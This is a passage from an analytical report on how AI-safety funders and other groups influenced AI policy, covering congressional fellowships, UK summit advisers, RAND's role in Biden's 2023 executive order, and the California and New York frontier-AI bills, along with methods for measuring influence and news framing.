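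Horizon then pays junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, $78,000 a year. Fellows in the main grade get $130,000, and those in a new senior grade get at least $190,000. Placements last six or twelve months, and fellows can sometimes stay for a second term. The host supervises and directs all their work. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) advertised a faster scheme that puts experienced people into federal offices for a year.

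Most of this is not unique to Horizon. The engineers' society IEEE-USA also sends fellows to Congress. According to its *General Information*, a committee interviews the candidates, the board approves them, and those chosen sign an agreement before attending a two-week orientation run by another scientific society.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which press accounts usually give as the legal basis for these placements, lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Fellows in a senator's or representative's own office instead come under their chamber's ethics rules. Broadly, House guidance allows a fellow to receive an outside salary if the placement is mainly educational and the work doesn't benefit the sponsor, and the Senate expects long-serving fellows to follow its code of conduct. Programmes describe themselves accordingly. TechCongress' *The Congressional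 Innovation Fellowship*, for example, describes its programme of placing technologists in congressional offices as first of all an education for the fellow.

The rule about benefit is fairly easy to apply to a company that sells chips, but much harder to apply to a donor whose only gain from a law is the belief that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

When a fellowship ends, the fellow leaves unless the host starts paying their salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, it said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and would place another 35 that year.

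### What Politico reported, and the replies

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A LessWrong post, *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, lists this story and others in the series on AI safety groups. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees drafting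 AI rules.

The critics in Politico's reporting feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now. Several also saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the White House, told Politico that limits on who may do "risky" work would favour today's leading companies. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would instead burden those companies most and exempt smaller ones. Their disagreement was about the effects of licensing, which can't be judged from who paid the fellows.

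Good Ventures lists the 2022 grant and Horizon publishes its fellows' placements, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems too strong for the funding. But a lobbyist or constituent who met one of these fellows in a senator's office could easily have assumed they were ordinary staff.

Fellows looked for offices that worked on AI, and those offices wanted people who understood it, so fellows would have been concentrated there even if Open Philanthropy had no view about who should go where. The concentration looks suspicious when compared with random placement. If Horizon had placed fellows with six of the 100 senators at random, all three of Schumer's partners would have had one only about once in 8,000 tries.

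Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and hosts decide together what the fellows work on. Horizon also refuses money from anyone who seems to want a particular policy outcome.

Horizon's reply about who directs the fellows is convincing, because a senator has no reason to let a fellow pursue someone else's agenda and can stop giving them work. Its claim to be independent of its funder was weaker in 2023 than it sounds, because the programme had only recently stopped carrying Open Philanthropy's name. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

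Horizon now says it has many donors, but outsiders can't easily check who they are. The tax filings behind Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that the two largest gifts of 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage accounts for other donors, whose names don't appear in the filings. Outsiders therefore have to trust Horizon to apply its policy on donors' motives honestly.

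Horizon told the Examiner that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs, but a programme can still tilt a debate if the people who want the job mostly share an outlook. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely, which is weak evidence on its own. The Examiner also cites essays that some fellows have published against the apocalyptic arguments and against heavy regulation, which anyone can read. A survey comparing the views of all applicants with those of the people Horizon chose would be better evidence than either.

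By 2025, according to the Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Think tanks that hosted fellows included the conservative Heritage Foundation and RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. These placements are evidence against a partisan operation, but they don't address an objection from Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He objects to fellows working on any policy in which their funder has an interest. "That is a conflict of interest," he told the Examiner, though he inaccurately described the funder, Good Ventures, as the AI industry.

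### Fellows funded by technology companies

Stretton's description fits another programme better. In December 2023 Politico reported that AI companies were helping to pay for fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* puts the numbers at five companies, including Microsoft and Google, and six researchers in Senate offices. The worry was that the companies could shape rules that would soon apply to them.

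The association had put the group together in a hurry. Knowledgespeak reported that candidates had two weeks to apply, that successful ones had two more to leave their jobs and move, and that more than 130 people applied. It also mentioned corporate sponsors alongside foundations and individuals, so the company funding was public. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note by a law firm that also lobbies, lists the hosts as Republicans Bill Cassidy and Mike Rounds, Democrats Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, and the Senate Banking Committee. The fellows had come from universities, federal agencies and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google.

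Rounds and Heinrich are also on Politico's October list. Two programmes with different backers had people in the same two offices, which supports the explanation that senators leading on AI took expert help from whoever offered it. The programmes aren't wholly separate, however. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page of grant data, lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress. A researcher comparing Horizon's fellows with "independent" ones would need to know that Horizon has funded both of the obvious comparison groups.

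Which arrangement is worse depends on whether one worries more about commercial interests or reliance on a single funder. The companies had a direct commercial stake in the rules, which Open Philanthropy mostly did not. But the companies' money reached the fellows through an old scientific society with several sponsors, while a single funder launched Horizon and paid most of its early costs. The salary funding does not show that fellows in either program gave slanted advice. Anyone who treats Horizon's placements as proof of influence must treat Microsoft's and Google's the same way.

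The AAAS programme has continued and become more competitive. Wood (2025) reports that the programme chose six AI fellows for 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates, and that one of the six, an engineering professor, would work on AI and health.

### Britain's advisers before the Bletchley summit

In Britain, ministers picked the advisers themselves. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the country would host the first global AI safety summit. He also appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair a £100 million AI taskforce and report directly to him and the technology secretary (UKTN, 2023). In August the government appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, to prepare the summit (Reuters, *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit*, 2023). Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which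 invests in start-ups.

The taskforce's advisory board included both AI researchers and security officials. Computer Weekly lists the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, as well as Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The Oxford academic Yarin Gal became the taskforce's first research director.

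Just before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation of these people's interests. It points out that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017. Byline Times (2023), which published the findings, said that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce and that some of its members were effective altruists. These are two different accusations, because a financial tie to DeepMind would give an adviser a reason to go easy on AI companies, while a belief in AI catastrophe would be a reason to restrict them.

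Officials had defended the appointments mainly on competence. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in August that Clifford's and Black's experience made them "perfectly placed" to prepare the talks. The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its first progress report that it wanted people who knew national security and AI research, and someone who saw AI in use on the front line, which is why it chose a doctor. It presented Clifford's place on the board as a sign of "coordination" between the taskforce and the summit. Both statements came before The Citizens' report, and neither dealt with financial interests.

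The government also quietly dismissed an independent board of eight experts who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Ministers who had made frontier AI their priority would plausibly hire a taskforce for it and lose interest in a board with a different focus, so the change in priorities may have caused the change in advisers.

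The dates partly support that reading. Hogarth refers to the coming summit on AI safety in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and Clifford was given his summit job two months after Sunak announced the event. So neither appointment can explain the decision to hold a summit on safety, although informal advice before June could. Hogarth and Clifford had much more opportunity to affect the agenda. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government defined the scope precisely, as the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, and that the summit made long-term risks prominent. Dated drafts of the agenda would show whether that scope came from them, from civil servants or from Sunak's own office.

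### Turning careers into data

To study such appointments systematically, researchers have to turn biographies into a table. They list everyone who passed through a programme, then search its website, LinkedIn, staff directories and university news pages for each person's jobs. Each job gets one row, with the person, employer, title, start and end dates, and who paid the salary. Researchers can then sort the employers into types (company, agency, congressional office, think tank, safety group) and count the moves between types.

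A data set that begins with fellowships can overstate their role in bringing people into government. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles a 2025 graduate who had already worked in Congress and was going back, this time as a Horizon fellow handling AI policy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Such a data set would credit Horizon with bringing the graduate there. Searching for "Horizon" would also miss members of the 2022 cohort whose biographies use the programme's old name. Congress's payroll records can't replace these searches, because they leave out people whom Congress doesn't pay.

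Even a perfect table wouldn't show what the fellowship did for its fellows, because they wanted policy jobs enough to apply and many might have found one anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for donors from when Horizon had placed about 50 people, reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows interviewed for it all felt that Horizon had affected their decision to go into government, but the review added that it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

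As with grants, applicants who narrowly missed out would make a good comparison group. If 90 of 100 fellows worked in policy three years later, and 75 of 100 of these applicants did too, the fellowship would account for about 15 of the 90 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

### Access, advice and changed decisions

A fellow who works in a senator's office has access, and one who writes a memo recommending a position gives advice. The fellow has changed a decision only if the office then does something it wouldn't otherwise have done. The reporting on Horizon proves access in many cases and gives a few examples of advice. According to the Examiner, one fellow's official profile mentions work on the House Foreign Affairs Committee "supporting export controls", and another fellow researched such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers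 them.

Access to Congress is valuable partly because AI advisers face little competition there. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, Transformer). Most staff cover AI alongside other subjects and get much of their technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. A well-informed fellow could have a lot of influence in such an office.

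Programmes describe their influence differently to different audiences. Horizon stresses to reporters that it advances no policy. In a call for applicants, reposted by After School Africa as *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, TechCongress claimed that its fellows had helped to organise Sam Altman's Senate hearing and had driven the enactment of a ban on imports from Xinjiang. The claim about the hearing is believable, because such help is ordinary staff work. An advertisement isn't enough to establish the much bigger claim that fellows drove the enactment of a law that passed with almost no opposition.

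The most suggestive case involves Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. While he hosted a Horizon fellow, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office didn't respond. Many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the risk of human extinction from AI. Banks might well have introduced the bill without any fellow.

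To find out whether fellows change what offices do, a researcher could apply the same before-and-after test as for grants, this time to similar offices with and without a fellow:

effect = (hosts after − hosts before) − (others after − others before)

If offices that host fellows go from two AI bills and letters a year to seven, and similar offices without fellows go from two to five, the estimated effect is the difference between the increases, five minus three, or two a year. The researcher should also record what each document asks for, since a fellow might change an office's position without increasing its output. Whoever codes the documents shouldn't know which offices had fellows.

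It is hard to find similar offices with and without fellows to compare, because the offices that want a fellow are usually already getting interested in AI. Representative Nate Moran, for example, introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026 and co-sponsored another on shutting models down in July, before he advertised for an AI fellow. Anyone who looked at his record in 2027 without checking the dates could easily credit the fellow with his interest in AI safety.

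Horizon's matching process offers a way around this problem. Most of its fellows receive several offers and accept one, so some offices must have made offers and been turned down. Those offices showed the same interest at the same time as the offices that hired the fellows, so they are a far better comparison than the rest of Congress. Some will have hired another fellow instead, and the researcher would have to exclude them or count them separately.

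Founders Pledge's review relies on interviews and the Examiner's investigation relies mostly on who worked where, and neither makes this comparison. With only the 15 congressional fellows the Examiner counted, the comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. For a single bill such as Banks's, dated drafts and emails would be more useful, especially if they showed who first proposed the chip provision and whether the fellow had arrived by then.

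## Tracing a proposal into law

With dated drafts and emails, researchers could study Banks's chip bill using what political scientists call process tracing. This is one of three common ways to judge whether an outside group changed a policy. The others are comparing what the group wanted with what it got and looking for the group's wording in the final text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and three later state bills are good test cases because people have argued publicly about who was behind each of them.

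### Three measures of influence and how each fails

Process tracing tests a causal claim by checking dated evidence for each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. For a think tank to have shaped a law, it must have proposed the measure before the government did, and the proposal must have reached the people drafting the law. The drafters must then have used it to write something they would not otherwise have written. Each step needs its own evidence, such as a publication, an email or a marked-up draft.

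The best evidence is usually private, and think tanks, like the fellowship programmes, may describe their influence differently to different audiences. A researcher who starts by suspecting one source will also tend to collect documents about that source, so other possible sources need the same attention.

Preference attainment is much quicker. The researcher puts the possible outcomes on a scale and measures how close the result came to each group's position:

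attainment = 1 − (distance from position to outcome ÷ length of scale)

Suppose a safety group wants companies to report accidents within one day, a trade association wants 30 days, and the law allows 15. The two positions are 29 days apart and the law is 14 days from the safety group's, so the safety group scores 1 − 14/29, or 0.52, and the association scores 0.48. A researcher can calculate these scores for hundreds of groups and laws.

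But a group can score well by luck. A group that wanted what the governor was already going to do gets a full score even if it did no lobbying. The score also depends on what groups say they want, so one that opens with an extreme demand looks weaker than one that asks for what it expects to get. And a group that prevented something worse gets no credit for that.

Text reuse occurs when passages in two documents match closely enough to suggest copying or a shared source. To find it, a program first splits each document into passages, because a long bill may copy only one clause. It then aligns pairs of passages word by word, allowing for small changes. A simple scoring rule adds two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each word that differs or is missing. For example, "report any safety incident within 72 hours" and "report each safety incident to the office within 72 hours"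 have six matching words. One word differs and three are missing from the first version, so the pair scores 12 − 4 = 8.

Bills share a lot of standard legal wording, which would produce thousands of false matches. The program therefore gives less weight to phrases that appear in many bills:

weight = ln(number of bills ÷ number containing the phrase)

In a collection of 1,000 bills, a phrase found in 900 gets a weight of about 0.1, and a phrase found in two gets about 6.2. Finally, the researcher uses dates to work out who copied whom. If a lobby group published its text in January and a legislator introduced a matching bill in March, the legislator probably copied the group, unless both copied something older.

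The best-known use of this method is a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Their software compared nearly a million state and federal bills with model bills that companies and advocacy groups had written for legislators to introduce. Over eight years, legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills almost entirely copied from these models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. *Text as Policy* (Linder and colleagues, 2020) checked a similar method on 500,000 state bills and found that bills the National Conference of State Legislatures had independently classed as covering the same policy shared a lot of text.

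Copying shows where the words came from, but not that the group persuaded anyone, since a legislator who already wanted the law may have used whatever text was available. The method also misses ideas that people restate in their own words. This is a serious problem for AI policy because a numerical threshold can pass through five documents without any two sentences matching.

*MAIR* (2021), a system from Warsaw, links AI research to policy documents through citations and authors' employers as well as similar content. A citation shows that somebody involved in the policy document at least knew of the paper. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares how strongly policies emphasise goals such as safety or national security. It uses cosine similarity, the measure in Farrell's climate study. As in that study, a high score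 doesn't show who copied whom, if anyone did.

### The computing threshold in Biden's executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its most contested part, section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the powerful models they were training, how they protected them from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too, but no company needed permission to train or release a model.

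Computing thresholds appeal to regulators because a company can estimate, before training starts, how much computing power it will use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order's threshold the first in force anywhere and puts it at roughly five times the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The idea was circulating before the order. In March 2023, Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, told a Senate committee that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), didn't include a numerical threshold. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers of the most capable models register with the government and report to it. A revised version of the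 paper gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, but it is dated 7 November, eight days after the order. Anyone naming the paper as the source of the number would therefore need to find it in the July version.

The closest match came on 19 September, 41 days before the order, when Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND who had previously worked on technology at the White House. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to RAND that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The order did cover all six subjects, but it was usually weaker than what Alstott had asked for.

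| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large jobs on them | Required reports on large clusters, and planned identity checks on foreign cloud customers only |
| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure | Made developers report what security they had |
| Have independent assessors test these models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results |
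| Create a safe harbour in which companies could share safety problems | Included nothing similar in section 4.2 |
| Make gene-synthesis companies check their customers' identities | Set up a screening framework, which bound mainly researchers with federal funding |
| Make them screen orders for dangerous sequences | Covered this in the same framework |

This comparison shows how much preference attainment depends on the scoring. Cruz in effect gave RAND six out of six. If a weaker version of a recommendation earns half a point and a missing one earns nothing, RAND scores 2.5 out of six, or 42%.

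The matching 10^26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest known models in 2023 took a little over 10^25 operations to train, and anyone who wanted a round figure that no existing model had reached would probably have chosen 10^26. The cluster thresholds don't match. The order set its level at 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Alstott's testimony also doesn't include the lower threshold for biological data. An earlier RAND memo containing that threshold would be much better evidence than the shared 10^26.

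### What Politico reported about RAND

The stronger evidence concerns RAND's access to the drafters. In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. According to Cruz's account of the reporting, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

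These accounts differ mostly in emphasis, because an initial recommendation can run to several pages of draft text. Under either account, RAND's proposals reached the drafters, so the second step in the process-tracing argument looks secure. The third step, that the drafters used them, is likely but rests on Politico's reporting. White House records would settle it, but people can't request them under the freedom of information law until January 2030. Even then, confidential advice to a president can stay closed for up to 12 years after he leaves office.

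Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The funder's records show two gifts. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another of $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could decide how to spend both, and he put the money into training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the study of how fields grow, recommended the October gift.

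The order of events makes it harder to argue that this money bought the proposal. Matheny had suggested tracking computing hardware in March, before either gift, and Alstott testified before the second one. The hope of a grant could have influenced them earlier, and Matheny's links with the funder went back years. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). But these dates are at least as consistent with the funder choosing someone who already agreed with it as with the funder changing his mind. RAND says it has policies to protect its researchers' independence, and Alstott wrote in his testimony that the opinions in it were his alone.

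Cruz presented the order mainly as a plan to censor speech, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. Its main funder, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so it was reasonable to ask about his financial interest. Cruz also wrote that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Matheny was a member when Biden signed the order, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

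### Other routes to the same order

The AI companies are an obvious alternative source. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. The paper warns that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. One author, Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, wrote in July 2024 that thresholds like the order's were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) quotes her alongside Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, who thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete.

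White House staff may also have had the idea themselves. In an interview, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), White House special adviser on AI Ben Buchanan described the order as a narrower and more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published before ChatGPT came out. That is believable for the parts of the order on hiring, housing and health care, but it explains less about section 4.2, because the Blueprint had no computing threshold.

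Buchanan isn't a fully separate route, however. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny had hired him from the Georgetown centre while working at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022. The university kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". So at least one of the people receiving RAND's advice had worked with the people giving it, and they probably already agreed on a good deal. That would have made the advice easier to accept, but it also makes it more likely that the White House would have written something similar without RAND.

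RAND probably helped shape the details of section 4, but nobody has shown that it led the government to want a reporting duty in the first place. Explaining why the government wanted one requires looking beyond RAND, because companies, academics and officials were all discussing the same measure by the summer of 2023.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied a list of five conditions under which groups of experts tend to persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, the subject is technical and has good data, the experts get involved before the matter becomes political, and they agree with one another more than their opponents do. The order met most of these conditions. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, also predicted that the experts' opportunity would shrink as AI became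 more political.

Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so section 4.2 lasted less than 15 months, whatever influence RAND had on it. By the time of the repeal, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but had not finalized it.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models can be used to test the industry in the same way. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign an earlier version in May. He postponed the signing, then approved a weaker text about two weeks later. Earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of access to new models before release, but the signed order encourages developers to give 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive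 order after postponement last month* (2026). The text in the Federal Register makes the arrangement voluntary and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

This is in some ways a better-documented case of influence than RAND's, because there are texts from before and after the lobbying to compare. The comparison still doesn't show how much of the change was due to Sacks and Zuckerberg. Trump had other advisers who disliked regulation, and he had repealed Biden's order without much persuasion.

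### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State bills are easier to trace than executive orders, because legislatures publish each version and the organisations involved often declare their involvement. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener's narrower SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December after negotiating changes.

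The three texts match in several places.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models derived from these |
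| Safety plan | Write one before training and publish an edited copy | Publish one and follow it | Write one before release and publish an edited copy |
| Accident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

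Some of these matches are much better evidence of copying than others. The 72-hour deadline is weak evidence because many laws use one, including the European Union's rules on data breaches. The 10^26 threshold was also well known from Biden's order by then. The $100 million figure could have come from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about that much, but anyone could have made the same calculation. The ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm" is far more distinctive. Hardly any other bill before 2024 would have contained that combination of words, so New York's drafters very likely took it from SB 1047 or from someone who had worked on it.

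A program that looked only for matching words would miss another possible link, between the fines in SB 1047 and those in New York's RAISE Act. SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million, the same as those in the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it. This could be a coincidence, and dated drafts of the New York bill would help to show whether it was.

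We can identify who was behind the California bills without text analysis, because organisations there can formally sponsor a bill. Sponsors usually help to develop the bill and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. SB 53's were Economic Security California Action, Encode (the same youth group under a shorter name) and the Secure AI Project. Encode also campaigned publicly for the RAISE Act. In the terms used earlier, this is openly declared joint action, and it explains why SB 53 resembles SB 1047. Other supporters were also open about their role. KSL reported that the Future of Life Institute had advocated for SB 1047 and for AI safety rules in other countries.

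The opposition was also organised, and much of it was just as open. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against SB 1047, as did trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The start-up investor Y Combinator gathered founders' signatures for another letter. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer required a model above the threshold. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. When Bores ran for Congress, the industry super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target.

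### What the bills lost on the way

Anthropic, an AI company, is the best-documented case of an outside organisation changing SB 1047. In July 2024, it wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if Wiener made several amendments, including dropping a proposed new state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener removed the agency, narrowed that power, and said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The request, its delivery, the change and Wiener's explanation are all on record, with dates. The record doesn't establish that the changes depended on Anthropic's request, because other critics had asked for some of them and Wiener might have made them anyway.

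Newsom vetoed the bill despite the concessions, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones used for sensitive purposes might be just as dangerous. The opponents would get a perfect score for preference attainment, but we can't infer from that score whether their campaign, the governor's own view, or both produced the veto.

Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. When Wiener first set out SB 53 in early 2025, it kept only the old bill's protection for employees who report dangers and its plan for a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report accidents in July, a few weeks after the experts had recommended more transparency. The sponsors had wanted these duties since 2024, but the timing suggests that the experts'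 report made them politically possible. The leading companies had already promised to publish safety plans, so the law mostly made an existing practice compulsory.

The final version of SB 1047 contained several requirements that the safety groups failed to get into SB 53. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers. Wiener put outside audits back into the July draft of SB 53, starting in 2030, but they were gone by September. The maximum fine fell to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue over $500 million.

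New York's RAISE Act also changed, after it had passed. Hochul negotiated amendments that made much of its text follow SB 53 instead of SB 1047. The act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and its maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A text comparison that used only the June version would therefore misidentify the law's main source.

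How much influence the safety groups had depends on whether the starting point is 2023 or SB 1047. In 2023, no American state required AI developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, and by the end of 2025 two of the largest states had laws that did. But the groups had given up nearly every provision of SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

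## Measuring how the news frames AI risk

While legislators were arguing over these laws, newspapers were publishing far more about AI than ever before. Several teams have counted articles and found that extinction was a small part of the coverage in every region they measured, though how small depends on what they counted. Critics of AI safety often say that stories about extinction took over the coverage and pushed aside the harms AI does now, and these counts test the first of those claims.

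### From articles to percentages

A researcher's choice of outlets, dates and search terms affects the results. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They found 163,314 suitable articles but could download only 42,853, because most of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their results therefore describe free news better than the subscription papers that many officials read.

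The next step is to write a codebook that defines each framing and gives examples. A simple one could use three of the narratives from the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). These three roughly match the framings of extinction, innovation and present harm.

Two people then code the same articles separately to see whether they agree. Their raw agreement is misleading when a framing is rare. Suppose 7% of articles mention extinction. Two coders who each ticked 7% of the articles at random, without reading any, would still agree on 87% of them (0.07² + 0.93²), nearly always that extinction was absent. Researchers therefore use measures that subtract chance agreement, such as kappa:

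kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If coders who did read the articles agreed on 95%, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.62. Researchers often draw only tentative conclusions from scores below 0.8. In Allaham and his colleagues' study, two coders sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm and scored 0.97 on a similar measure.

A language model can then code the thousands of articles that nobody has time to read, and the researcher compares its labels with human ones on a test sample. Suppose 80 articles in the sample are about extinction, and the model labels 100 that way, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, and its recall is 75% because it found 60 of the 80. F1, the usual summary of the two, is 0.67. The model also inflates extinction's share of the sample by a quarter, because it counts 100 articles instead of 80.

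OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.60 on the categories in the 27-country study, so Allaham and colleagues reported results only for the six categories it identified fairly reliably. It scored much higher, 0.90, on the different set of categories in their second study, of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025).

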